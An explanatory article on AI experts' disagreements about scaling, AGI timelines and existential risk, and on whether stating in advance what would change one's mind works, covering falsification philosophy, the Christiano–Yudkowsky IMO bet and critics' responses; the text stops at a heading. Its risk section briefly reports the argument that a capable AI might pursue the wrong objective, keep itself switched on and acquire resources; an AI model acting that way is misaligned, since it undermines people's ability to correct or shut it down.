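# What AI experts say would change their minds, and whether saying so works

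## AI experts' disagreements and the question of what would settle them

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about how far present methods can go, how soon machines will match people at most intellectual work, and how dangerous such machines would be. Equally respected researchers hold opposite views on all of these questions, and years of rapid progress have not brought them closer to agreement. Argument alone seldom moves either side, so some researchers have begun asking each other what they would have to see to change their minds. Some have answered publicly, naming dates, probabilities, and tasks that no machine could yet do. A *stated condition* is an observable event that a person says in advance would make them revise a view. Philosophers were debating whether stating such conditions does any good in science generally long before anyone raised the question about AI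 researchers.

### Three disputes

Most of the well-known AI systems of the past decade use deep learning, in which a computer adjusts the millions or billions of numbers inside a many-layered network of simple units until the network's outputs fit a large body of examples. A large language model (LLM), such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a network that engineers first train to predict the next piece of a text. Scaling means building a bigger version of the same kind of network and training it on more data with more computing power. Some researchers expect scaling, with refinements, to lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do most intellectual work as well as people. Others think the method lacks something that size cannot supply. In early 2025, Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, said that "just scaling up LLMs" would not reach human-level AI (Fortune,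 2025), while Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, thought AGI might come as early as 2026. Academics mostly sided with LeCun at the time. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of 475 people by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scholarly society, in which 76% called it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling current approaches would produce AGI. Respondents could choose their topics, so the 76% may describe only those who cared to answer on AGI. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a similar result from 111 experts, 27% of whom agreed that existing methods can produce AGI. Both surveys are old by the standards of the field. The meaning of "current approaches" also changes as engineers add techniques to the networks, so two people can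 watch the same success and still disagree about whether scaling produced it.

Experts' dates for AGI differ by decades, partly because the term is ambiguous. In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked 2,778 published AI researchers when machines would do every *task* better and more cheaply than people (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). The combined answers gave an even chance by 2047. When the question was about every *occupation*, the date moved to 2116, although an occupation is little more than a bundle of tasks. The answers also depended on the form of the question. Researchers asked to name the year with a 50% chance put it 17 years off, while those asked for probabilities for fixed years gave answers that implied 34 years. Two more recent sources also report experts' answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their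 AI Timelines* covers a standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters (generalists with a measured record of accurate forecasts in tournaments), and the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* covers 59 people at an invitation-only meeting on existential risk.

| Who answered | When | What counts as arrival | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published AI researchers (Grace and colleagues) | October 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
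| Expert panel (Forecasting Research Institute) | April–May 2026 | Most panelists agree that a commercial system beats the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of useful desk tasks in every such occupation, at no more than five times the cost | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| AI safety leaders (*Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk*) | February 2026 | Machines could fully automate over 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, manual ones included | 2033 |

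The panel's experts gave only an 80% chance that AGI would arrive before 2100, so their unconditional median date is somewhat later than 2050. That is around two decades later than the safety leaders' date, and the different definitions of AGI do not obviously explain the gap. The panel's definition sets a higher bar for desk work, but the safety leaders' definition included manual jobs such as building and cutting hair, which several of them said pushed their dates back. Selection probably explains more, because people who think AGI is near are more likely to make a career of its dangers. Some forecasters expect a decisive step even sooner. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicted that an AI able to match an AI company's own researchers would arrive during 2027, according to Wennerberg (2026) in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*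 Selection and definitions do not explain all the disagreement, however. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review that language models drafted and researchers at the RAND research organization checked, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) observe that people with similar training, in the same organization and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

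Experts also disagree about how dangerous AI is. AAAI (2025), a report on the state of the field, traces the worry to the difficulty of specifying a machine's objectives correctly. A machine more capable than people might pursue the wrong objective, and staying switched on and acquiring resources would help it with almost any objective it had. Sceptics reply that AI systems are tools without drives of their own, and that their owners can turn them off. Field found that experts' beliefs cluster around these two pictures, the controllable tool and the uncontrollable agent, and that the experts least worried about catastrophe were also the least familiar with the arguments for worrying. However, only about one in ten of the people Field contacted replied, and most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a single fellowship. Field cites individual estimates of the risk ranging from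 effectively zero (LeCun) to 99% (the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy). In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (Irving, 2026), the safety researcher Geoffrey Irving puts the chance that "we all die" at about 50%.

Groups of experts disagree less than individuals do, but they are still far apart. Using data from Grace and colleagues' survey of researchers, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives a median estimate of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment from AI. The safety leaders' median for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, with answers ranging from 5% to 95%. When O'Donovan and colleagues asked 4,260 researchers in mid-2024 what one thing most worried them about AI, only 3% of the answers were about existential risk. Misuse, misinformation and jobs were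 each mentioned more often. This is compatible with the 5% median, since someone can give extinction that chance and still worry more about something likelier. Concern has probably grown since then. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that describes a "real risk" of AI progress outpacing people's ability to understand or control the results.

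O'Donovan and colleagues also object to asking for such probabilities, because they think it treats researchers as if they had privileged access to the future and hides how uncertain and varied their opinions are. AAAI traces AI researchers' reluctance to speculate about the future to the "winters" that followed earlier overpromising, when they learned to leave such speculation to philosophers. Asking researchers what would change their minds partly avoids this problem, since someone who refuses to estimate the probability of extinction may still be able to name something they would be astonished to see a machine do.

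### Where the question comes from

The best-known philosophical source of this request is Karl Popper. As a young man, he was struck by the contrast between Einstein's physics and the psychology of Freud and Adler. Einstein's theory predicted that starlight would bend by a definite amount near the Sun, and observations of the 1919 eclipse could have shown that it did not. No human behaviour seemed able to contradict the psychologists' theories. Adler's theory, for example, used feelings of inferiority to explain both a man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and a man who dies trying to save the child. Popper concluded that a theory belongs to science only if it rules something out. In *Conjectures and Refutations* (1963) he added that "criteria of refutation have to be laid down beforehand", because a clever defender who already knows the result can nearly always find a reading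 of the theory that fits it. His demand therefore applies to the people who hold a theory as well as to the theory itself, since they have to say what would count against it before they know how the test will come out.

The British philosopher Antony Flew turned this into a personal challenge in a short 1950 paper, "Theology and Falsification". He adapted a parable of John Wisdom's in which two explorers find a clearing with flowers and weeds. One of them is sure that a gardener tends it. They keep watch, put up an electric fence and patrol with bloodhounds, but detect nobody. The believer says that the gardener is invisible, then that he is also intangible and has no scent. The sceptic finally asks how such a gardener differs from no gardener at all. Flew complained that a bold claim can be killed by "a thousand qualifications", and he asked religious believers what would make them give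 up their belief in God's love or existence.

Basil Mitchell's reply to Flew applies well beyond theology. He imagined a member of a wartime resistance who meets a stranger, comes to trust him completely, and later sees him in the uniform of the occupying police. The partisan admits that this counts against the stranger but goes on trusting him. Mitchell thought nobody could say in advance how much evidence of this kind it would take to make the partisan's trust silly. If he was right, a person can be responsive to evidence and still have no honest answer to Flew's question.

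There is a logical difficulty besides the personal one. The French physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out in 1906 that physicists never test a hypothesis by itself, and the American philosopher W. V. Quine extended the point to all knowledge in 1951. A theory T yields a prediction O only with the help of auxiliary assumptions A, about the instruments, for example, or the surrounding conditions. The inference runs:

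- If T and A are both true, then O will happen.
- O did not happen.
- So T is false, or A is false, or both are.

When a prediction fails, logic alone does not show whether to give up the theory or another assumption behind the prediction. In the early nineteenth century, Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's laws predicted. Astronomers kept the laws and dropped the assumption that they knew all the planets, and in 1846 they found Neptune almost exactly where calculations had placed it. Mercury also strayed from its predicted path, and the problem looked the same at the time. Astronomers again proposed an unknown planet, which they named Vulcan, but it did not exist, and in 1915 Einstein explained Mercury's orbit with a new theory of gravity.

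People can also defend their views against the results of AI tests by questioning auxiliary assumptions. When a model fails at a task, someone who believes in scaling can blame the wording of the request or too little training. When it succeeds, a doubter can say that the answers were in its training data. Either may be correct. Sarma and colleagues note that researchers have found material from widely used evaluations in training data, so the doubter's assumption is sometimes true.

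Imre Lakatos, a Hungarian-born philosopher who worked alongside Popper in London, was more lenient. He argued around 1970 that scientists work in research programmes. Each programme has a hard core of claims that its members agree not to give up, and a "protective belt" of auxiliary assumptions that they adjust when predictions fail. He thought this was reasonable because new theories start out with problems, and most would not survive if scientists dropped them at the first bad result. One of his cases was William Prout's claim of 1815 that the atomic weights of the elements are whole multiples of hydrogen's. Chemists measured chlorine's at about 35.5, and the claim looked refuted for most of a century, until they learned that ordinary chlorine is a mixture of two kinds of atom with weights close to 35 and 37. Lakatos also put Popper's question to Newton's physics, and remarked that Newtonians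 had never agreed on any observation that would make them abandon it.

Lakatos calls a research programme progressive as long as the adjustments that protect it lead to new predictions, some of which come true, as in the search for Neptune. He calls it degenerating when each adjustment only explains away the latest failure. Paul Feyerabend, his friend and critic, objected that this gave scientists no way to tell when to stop, since a degenerating programme may always recover later. Lakatos more or less conceded the point, and asked only that those who stay with such a programme admit how badly it is doing. One way to supply a deadline is to state what would change one's mind and by what date, though the date may be badly chosen.

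### What "works" could mean

Sarma and colleagues advise policymakers that anyone who has planned on AGI arriving late should revise the plan if AI systems become able to complete multiweek software projects on their own, or if they come to automate more than half of AI research. Asking whether such conditions work could mean asking whether they are clear, whether people act on them once they are met, or whether they are accurate.

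A condition is clear if someone other than its author could judge whether it has been met. The conditions above are only moderately clear. "Multiweek" could refer to a skilled person's time or to the machine's, and half of AI research could mean half of the hours or half of the ideas. Forecasters deal with this by writing *resolution criteria*, the rules by which a judge decides whether a predicted event happened. AI researchers often use a *benchmark*, a fixed set of test problems on which they score AI systems, because a score leaves less to argue about. But Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that AI systems now reach the top scores within months on tests meant to stay hard for years. A condition based on a benchmark can therefore stay clear after the score has stopped being very informative.

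Follow-through means that the person revises their view when the event occurs. Checking it requires a record of what they thought before and after, and ideally of how large a revision they promised, expressed in probabilities. Without that record, a person can change only their tone and still appear to have followed through. They may also refuse to revise their view, explaining that the condition was badly worded from the start. That explanation may be a fair correction or a way to protect the view from contrary evidence.

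Experts are asked what would change their minds so that their views become more accurate, but following through does not guarantee accuracy. An astronomer who had promised in 1840 to abandon Newton's theory if Uranus kept straying from its predicted orbit would have had to do so just before the discovery of Neptune, which explained the deviations within that theory. Accuracy is also the hardest of these to observe in the AI disputes. Nobody can fully score a forecast of AGI for 2033 or 2050 until those years have passed, and even then people may disagree about whether AGI has arrived. Forecasts of catastrophe are even harder to score. Humanity's survival through the century would fit an estimate of 5% almost as well as one of 25%, and if humanity does not survive, there may be nobody left to score the forecasts. Most of the evidence about accuracy therefore has to come from nearer questions,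 such as next year's benchmark scores, and from sciences where the answers are already known.

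## What a stated condition commits a person to, in probabilities

People who say what would change their minds seldom say by how much. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had led OpenAI's work on aligning language models, did so in February 2022. Late in 2021 he had argued about the future of AI with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers to warn that AI could destroy humanity. They disagreed, among other things, about how likely an AI was to win a gold medal by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for secondary-school students. Christiano put the chance at 8% and Yudkowsky at 16% or more. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano set out the terms of their bet and said that if he lost, he would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to something like 40%, and his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to perhaps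 50%.

Christiano didn't define either term. *Transformative AI* usually means AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. *Takeoff* is the transition from AI about as capable as people to AI far beyond them, and a *hard takeoff* takes days or months rather than years. In a 2018 essay, Christiano had proposed an economic test that counts a takeoff as slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

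### How far evidence should move a belief

Bayes' rule, after the eighteenth-century English minister Thomas Bayes, gives the size of the revision that a piece of evidence calls for. It is easiest to use with odds. A probability of 25% is the same as odds of 1 to 3, because the claim is a third as likely to be true as to be false. The rule is then a single multiplication:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

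The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. If a medical test comes out positive for 90% of sick people and 5% of healthy ones, a positive result has a ratio of 18. Evidence that is equally probable either way has a ratio of 1 and should not change how probable a person thinks the claim is.

Christiano gave a before and an after, so anyone can work out the ratios he was implicitly using:

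- For transformative AI by 2040, the odds go from 1/3 (25%) to 2/3 (40%), so the ratio is 2.
- For a hard takeoff, the odds go from 3/7 (30%) to 1 (50%), so the ratio is 7/3, or about 2.3.

He gave a gold medal an 8% chance overall. Combined with the first ratio, that implies a 12.8% chance of a gold if transformative AI is going to arrive by 2040 (0.08 × 0.40 / 0.25) and a 6.4% chance if it is not. A gold was therefore unlikely in both cases, and only twice as likely in the first. Calculating these conditional probabilities is a good check on a promised update, because a person may find that they believe their stated figures but not the conditional ones.

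Christiano's reason for the first update was that a gold would be direct evidence that powerful AI was coming sooner, or was at least technically possible sooner. His reason for the second was that he expected AI to improve gradually as companies scaled up machine learning, and a gold by 2025 would have come well ahead of that schedule. He would have taken it as a sign that progress depended more on engineering effort and on what people chose to work on, so that an ability could appear abruptly once somebody made a serious attempt at it.

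### What follows if no machine wins

A promise to revise upward after one result carries an obligation about the other result. Today's probability has to equal the average of the probabilities one expects to hold afterwards, with each weighted by the chance of ending up there. Yudkowsky gave this rule the name *conservation of expected evidence* in a 2007 essay. For Christiano's first claim, with x as his probability if nobody wins gold:

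0.25 = 0.08 × 0.40 + 0.92 × x

This gives x = 23.7%. He didn't publish this figure, but it follows from the ones he did publish. The same calculation for a hard takeoff gives 28.3%.

| Claim | Before | If an AI wins gold | Likelihood ratio of a win | If none does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI by 2040 | 25% | 40% | 2 | 23.7% |
| Hard takeoff | 30% | 50% | 2.3 | 28.3% |

Suppose he had planned to raise his probability to 40% after a gold and otherwise keep it at 25%. At 25%, he should be willing to sell, for 25 cents, a ticket that pays a dollar if transformative AI arrives by 2040. After a gold, he would consider 40 cents a fair price to buy it back, and he would lose 15 cents. Without a gold, he would buy it back for 25 cents and break even. He could lose money but never make any by trading at prices he considers fair, so those prices are inconsistent.

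The rise after a gold is 15 points and the fall without one is about 1.3, in inverse proportion to the chances of the two outcomes (8% for a gold and 92% for none). This is why surprising events can move people a lot and expected ones only a little. Whatever Christiano believed about the link between olympiads and transformative AI, he could not coherently have gone above 27.2% or below 18.5% if there was no gold. A gold could in principle have moved him to any probability, but how far it should move him depends on the likelihood ratio. An event can be very surprising and still irrelevant, like the exact numbers drawn in a lottery.

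The small changes in probability are easy to forget because they are due when nothing happens. Someone who becomes more confident after each breakthrough, but no less confident after each uneventful year, will grow more confident over time whether or not the claim is true. A sceptic who counts only the failures will grow less confident in the same way.

### Credit for the better forecast

The stake was reputation, which Christiano measured in *bits*. One forecaster's credit over another is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities they gave to what happened. Yudkowsky had said "at least 16%", and after emailing him Christiano treated this as exactly 16%.

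- If an AI wins gold, Yudkowsky earns log2(16/8) = 1 bit.
- If none does, the comparison is between 92% and 84%, and Christiano earns log2(92/84), or about 0.13 bits.

The logarithm is convenient because credit from separate bets can be added up. It also penalizes exaggeration. If Yudkowsky had said 32%, he would have earned two bits from a gold, but Christiano would have earned 0.44 bits if there was no gold. With the figures they actually gave, each man could expect a very small gain by his own probabilities. Both thought a gold unlikely, so Yudkowsky would earn the bit for having given it a higher probability than Christiano did.

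Christiano first wrote that anyone who had trusted him and Yudkowsky equally should trust Yudkowsky twice as much if an AI won gold. One commenter thought this far too strong and suggested a factor of 1.05. Christiano largely agreed and moved the sentence to a footnote. He explained that the bet compared a few hours of thought by each person, while people really wanted to know whose general picture of AI was right. The factor of two is correct if nothing else is known about the two forecasters, which is rarely the case.

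### A medal and a hard problem

IMO contestants get six problems, each marked out of seven. *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* (2025), from Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, reports that a gold medal required full marks on five problems in seven of the ten contests before 2025, and on four in the other three. Christiano worried that this made the medal a noisy measure. Software could already solve many geometry problems and some kinds of algebra mechanically, and with four contests to try, one might happen to suit machines. A former IMO medallist made the same point in the comments in 2022, writing that a specialized program might score 35 points on the five easiest problems of 2015 with no hope of solving the sixth.

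Christiano's real doubt was whether machines could solve the hardest problems, which he gave only a 4% chance. He also wrote a rule for choosing the problem in advance. It would normally be the sixth, but it would be the third if the sixth was geometry, or if the third was combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arranging) and the sixth was algebra.

The exception mattered in 2024, perhaps sooner than Christiano expected. Two Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, solved four problems, enough for a silver medal. These included the sixth, which almost no human contestant solved, but it was an algebra problem, and AlphaProof solved it with a long and tedious case-by-case argument. Under Christiano's rule, the third problem was the one that counted because it was combinatorics, and AlphaProof failed to solve it. AlphaProof had also taken days rather than hours.

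Christiano had given a bronze or silver about a 20% chance and said that he would not make any of his updates if one happened. That is reasonable if silver is still the best result at the deadline. But ignoring a silver when it happens, before the deadline, conflicts with conservation of expected evidence. A silver in 2024 made a gold in 2025 more likely. If a gold would raise his probability of transformative AI, the silver should have raised it too, unless it counted against transformative AI in some other way.

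### The result

Neither man had fixed all the details. Yudkowsky had spoken of the technical capability existing by the end of 2025, Christiano of an AI built before the contest. In 2025, with the last contest approaching, Christiano wrote much longer resolution criteria for a question on the play-money prediction site Manifold, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. The developers had to have the system ready by 15 July, run it within the human time limit, and leave it alone once they had seen the problems. They could not make a hundred attempts and report the best. Partial credit would not count, but Christiano would accept a company's own grading if it looked defensible. He would have said 10% rather than 8% if companies had been free to try until the end of the year.

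On 19 July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental language model had solved five of the six problems in that year's IMO. Google DeepMind announced the same result two days later, and both scored 35 points out of 42, exactly the threshold for gold. The IMO's graders marked Google's solutions, while three former medallists marked OpenAI's. The mathematician Terence Tao warned against simple comparisons with human contestants, since the time, help and number of attempts a company allows can greatly change the difficulty. Christiano's criteria dealt with several of these points, though outsiders had to take OpenAI's word that it had met them. The market, which had stood at 45% shortly before the contest, resolved yes, and Christiano confirmed the result, which gave Yudkowsky his one bit of evidence.

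In 2025, problem 3 was number theory and problem 6 was combinatorics, so Christiano's rule picked problem 6 as the hardest. Neither system found even the right answer to it. For this reason, Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, called the bet's result "not super clear cut" in *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* (2025). Yudkowsky had never given a probability that the hardest problem would be solved, so Christiano earned no credit for being right about it.

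It did affect how far he had committed to revise his estimate. Christiano had written that if an AI won gold in some of the years but not all, without being able to solve the hardest problems, his update would be "somewhat more limited but in the same direction". This is what happened, and he had not said how much more limited the update would be. A likelihood ratio of 1.5 instead of 2 would have taken him from 25% to 33%, and almost any figure between 25% and 40% would fit his words. He had given an AI an 8% chance of winning gold and a 4% chance of solving the hardest problem, so at least half of the chance he gave to a gold was for a gold without the hardest problem. This was the most likely way for him to lose, and he had not committed to a number for it.

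### How informative the gold was

*We didn't learn much from the IMO* (Epoch AI, 2025) bases its argument on difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team, on a scale where 5 is easy and 50 is what Chen calls "brutal". The five problems that AI systems solved at the International Mathematical Olympiad were rated from 5 to 25, and the sixth was rated 50. Google's Gemini Deep Think had already solved a problem rated 30 from a US contest, and AlphaProof had solved one rated 40. A modest improvement and a large one would both have produced five solutions and one failure, so the result barely favors either explanation (a likelihood ratio close to 1). Epoch AI did find progress in reliability, because each system completed five proofs without a logical gap, with a single submission per problem and no program that could automatically check an argument written in ordinary language.

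This was partly luck, since only one other year since 2000 had five or more problems rated 25 or lower. Epoch AI had also published what each outcome would mean before the contest. It warned that even a gold from AlphaProof might show nothing new, and that a gold from a language model would mainly show that such models were getting better at proofs. It said the result to watch for was a creative solution. The deflating verdict afterwards was therefore close to what Epoch AI had promised.

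One forecast fits less well. Epoch AI had given only a 5% chance that a language model would produce either a qualitatively creative solution or any solution to problem 3 or 6, and both models solved problem 3. An outcome rated that unlikely would normally call for a big revision, but problem 3 was unusually easy in 2025. More than 15% of contestants solved it, a higher share than for any third problem in the previous decade. The forecast had used problem 3 as a stand-in for "a very hard problem", which it wasn't that year. The contestants' marks support this explanation independently of anyone's views about AI, so it seems fair to discount the surprise. Greg Burnham, who wrote both pieces, also admitted that he hadn't expected language models to get this good at proofs so soon.

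Epoch AI and Christiano answered slightly different questions. Epoch AI asked what the gold added to what people knew in early July 2025, whereas Christiano's 8% dated from early 2022. Mowshowitz reproduces a series of median forecasts that put the first AI gold in 2043 as of July 2021, in 2029 a year later, and in 2026 by July 2024. Someone who began with Christiano's numbers and then came to share the market's 45% should already have been at about 31% for transformative AI by 2040 (0.45 × 40% + 0.55 × 23.7%), if nothing else had changed their mind. The announcement would then have raised their estimate by 9 points rather than 15. A person can therefore respond fully to a result but change their estimate very little when it arrives, if they made most of the change earlier as the result came to look more likely.

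### Whether Christiano's probabilities moved

Christiano conceded the bet, which settles who gets the credit. He does not appear to have published revised figures for transformative AI or a hard takeoff since July 2025, so it is unknown whether he made the updates he promised.

The 25% was also out of date long before the contest. In late 2023, in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, Christiano gave a 40% chance that by 2040 there would be AI capable of building a Dyson sphere, a structure that captures a large part of a star's energy. This is, if anything, a harder milestone than transformative AI. He called the 40% an old number, thought his other estimates might imply 60%, and described them all as "pretty made up". So he seems to have reached the promised probability well before any machine won gold, and for other reasons.

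A promise to go "from 25% to 40%" has no clear meaning for someone who is already at 40%. The likelihood ratio transfers better to a new starting probability. A ratio of 2 raises 40% to 57%, and 60% to 75%. But the ratio can also become outdated. If ChatGPT and its successors had already taught Christiano most of what a gold would have, the gold should count for less. The timing of the event matters too. In the comments on *I bet USD500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026*, someone who seems from the replies to be Christiano wrote that a gold in 2023 would make him expect transformative AI "well before 2030". Another commenter asked how this fitted with the 40% by 2040. The two statements are compatible, since a gold in 2023 would have been more surprising than one in 2025, but the original promise did not distinguish between the years.

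His 2025 comments on the market show some of the revision, though without probabilities for the larger claims. He wrote that public progress in mathematics since 2021 had been near the 90th percentile of what he had expected. He recalled first thinking, in 2021, that a gold by 2025 was out of reach, then raising his estimate within the week after looking at actual problems and medal thresholds. He suspected that wanting to be consistent with that first reaction had kept his final estimate of 8% too low. He also thought he had overrated the difficulty of tasks in a field he knew well, and that Yudkowsky had naturally picked the prediction he most disagreed with. These explanations have little to do with how AI works, so they are a reason to read less into the lost bet.

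### The questions they could not bet on

Christiano had warned from the start that the bet tested one intuition about a field he had never worked in. It was weak evidence about whether progress is smooth where many people are competing, because few had invested in theorem proving, and about extrapolating trends, because there was almost no trend to extrapolate. It was also weak evidence about the nature of intelligence, because he and Yudkowsky were hopeful about similar methods for proving theorems. They had looked for disagreements on these deeper questions but had found none clear enough to bet on.

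Yudkowsky proposed several events he thought were more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, such as the world economy doubling in some four-year period before the world ends, or someone spending $10 trillion on training a single model. Christiano did not expect the $10 trillion model either, at least not until humanity had faced the main danger from AI. He was willing to bet on fast growth, but Yudkowsky could hardly have won that bet before 2045 unless the world was about to end. Researchers have since looked for better questions more systematically, by estimating how much each answer would change a person's forecast.

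In the same exchange, Christiano said that worldviews do not usually get falsified "so much as modestly undermined". The arithmetic supports this. Suppose an observer favours one forecaster's picture of AI over another's at odds of 9 to 1. If each result like the IMO gold provided a full bit of evidence, halving the odds, three would bring them nearly to even. If each shifted the odds only by the factor of 1.05 that the commenter proposed, it would take 45. For this reason Christiano wanted a larger portfolio of bets, but the two never assembled one. After the market resolved, one reader of the original post said they had "lost track of what the actual generating models of this disagreement were".

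## What critics of deep learning said would change their minds, and what they did

Christiano put numbers on his condition and conceded the bet when a machine met it. The best-known critics of deep learning have mostly just named tasks, without saying how likely success was or how much it would change their minds. AI systems have since done some of those tasks, and opponents regularly accuse the critics of *moving the goalposts*, or replacing a standard with a harder one after a machine has met it.

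But a critic who replies that the machine has not done quite what they had in mind may be telling the truth. One way to check is to see whether that qualification was already part of the view they published before the result. If it wasn't, it may still be correct, but the critic has changed their view and should say so.

### Hofstadter on chess and language

Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist at Indiana University, never said what would change his mind about AI, but he made a prediction that served nearly as well. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) he wrote that no program able to play only chess would ever beat everybody. He thought a program that good would need general intelligence, and might turn down a game because it was bored and would rather talk about poetry. In 1996 IBM's Deep Blue, which could only play chess, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in one game. Hofstadter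 told the *New York Times* that year that he used to think chess required thought and now realized that it did not. Deep Blue won a match against Kasparov in 1997.

Hofstadter was conceding a mistake, though it sounds like he was moving the goalposts. He had believed that championship chess needs general intelligence and that machines were a long way from having any. Deep Blue refuted the first belief, and without it a win at chess is hardly evidence about the second. But the same reply can be made about every task. Hofstadter's book credits the computer scientist Larry Tesler with the remark that AI is whatever hasn't been done yet. Someone who gives this reply every time will keep revising their view of what the tasks require without ever revising their view of machines.

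Hofstadter eventually revised his view of machines. In June 2022 he was still publishing absurd answers from GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020. Asked when the Golden Gate Bridge was moved across Egypt for the second time, it would give a date. In an interview a year later he said that his core beliefs were collapsing. He had expected machines to rival people only in the very distant future, and now he thought they might soon eclipse humanity. He named no single cause, but described a series of defeats for his old view in chess, Go, translation and finally conversation. Basil Mitchell's partisan might lose his trust in the stranger in the same way, at a point that nobody could have named beforehand. Hofstadter did not give up all his old views at once. In July 2023 he complained in *The Atlantic* that an essay GPT-4 had written in his voice was nothing like him.

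### Chollet, Mitchell and the ARC puzzles

François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, devised one of the clearest tests any critic has offered. His paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much practice it gets. By this definition, skill alone does not show intelligence, because engineers can make a machine good at almost any fixed task with enough training data. The paper introduced the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles on small grids of coloured cells. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after some change, such as filling in enclosed shapes, and the solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. Chollet wrote that no existing technique, including deep learning, seemed able to handle them.

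In June 2024, Chollet told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel that he would change his mind about LLMs if he saw a critical mass of cases in which a model adapted on the spot to tasks unlike anything in its training data. Patel asked whether a model that scored 80% on ARC within a year would be AGI. Chollet said that was quite possible, though he would most like to see that score from a model trained only on the basic knowledge that the puzzles assume. He also thought that the industry's focus on LLMs had delayed AGI by five to ten years. Voss (2026) was still quoting that remark two years later in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*.

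OpenAI's o3 passed 80% six months after the interview. On 20 December 2024 it scored 75.7% on ARC puzzles that the organizers had kept unpublished, and 87.5% with about 170 times as much computing. GPT-4o had scored about 5%. Chollet announced the result himself. He wrote that o3 adapted to new tasks in a way that no GPT model had, and he told readers to update their intuitions about AI. He also denied that o3 was AGI, because it failed some puzzles that people find very easy. He wrote that AGI will have arrived when people can no longer invent tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI.

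That last criterion is harder to meet than the one to which he had answered "quite possibly" when talking to Patel. It is also open-ended, since someone can always try another kind of puzzle. But o3 had been trained on some of ARC's public puzzles, the sort of preparation he had told Patel he would rather exclude. He had also been planning a harder version of the test long before o3. He released it in March 2025, and by December an OpenAI model had scored above 50% on it.

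People also disagreed about whether an LLM had done it. Chollet guessed that o3 searched through many possible chains of reasoning before answering, which would make it resemble the mixture of deep learning and program search that he had long recommended. An OpenAI researcher described the previous model as just an LLM with reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and o3 as more of the same. o3 supports Chollet's claim that LLMs alone would fail if his guess is right, and refutes it if the researcher is right. In August 2025 Chollet said that he now expected AGI in about five years rather than ten, because models had begun to adapt to new tasks. He had told Patel in advance that this would change his mind, so he came closer than most critics to doing what he had said he would.

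Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute and a former student of Hofstadter's, does not seem to have published a condition as definite as Chollet's. She studies whether a machine that solves a puzzle has grasped the idea behind it. In 2023 she and two colleagues released ConceptARC, which has 30 tests for each of 16 simple ideas, such as one thing being inside another. A solver that has grasped an idea should be able to solve all its variations. People got about 90% of the tests right, and GPT-4 got at most about a third.

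In a 2025 follow-up, some newer models matched people's accuracy when they received the grids as text. Mitchell's group reported this plainly, then compared the rules the models gave for their answers with the rules the puzzles' designers intended. The models relied much more often than people did on surface features that happened to produce the right answer. The group added the requirement for correct rules only after models had begun to give correct answers, though it had built ConceptARC because of the worry about shortcuts. The added requirement could also help the models. When they received the grids as images, their accuracy fell sharply, but many of the rules they gave were right, so a score based only on answers understated their ability.

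### LeCun on what text leaves out

LeCun has mostly said what LLMs will never do. In January 2022 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that when you push a table, the objects on it move too. He argued that no text states this, so even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn it. By the following year, ordinary chatbots answered the question correctly. LeCun kept his larger claim that text cannot provide an understanding of the physical world. One right answer is weak evidence against that claim, but because he said "never", the failed prediction ought to lower confidence in the underlying theory somewhat.

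From 2023 he also used a mathematical argument. It assumes that each word an LLM produces has a probability e of taking the answer off course, and that the model can't correct the error afterwards. An answer of n words is then correct with probability (1 − e)^n. If e is 0.1%, an answer of 1,000 words is correct 37% of the time, and one of 10,000 words almost never is. The weak point is the second assumption, since a model can correct a mistake if it notices it or works with a program that checks each step.

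LeCun has since left Meta to found AMI, a company that builds "world models", which are meant to learn about the physical world as a child does. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that at a conference in July 2026 he called LLMs useful and good at handling sequences of symbols, but repeated that they would not lead to real intelligence.

### Marcus's lists

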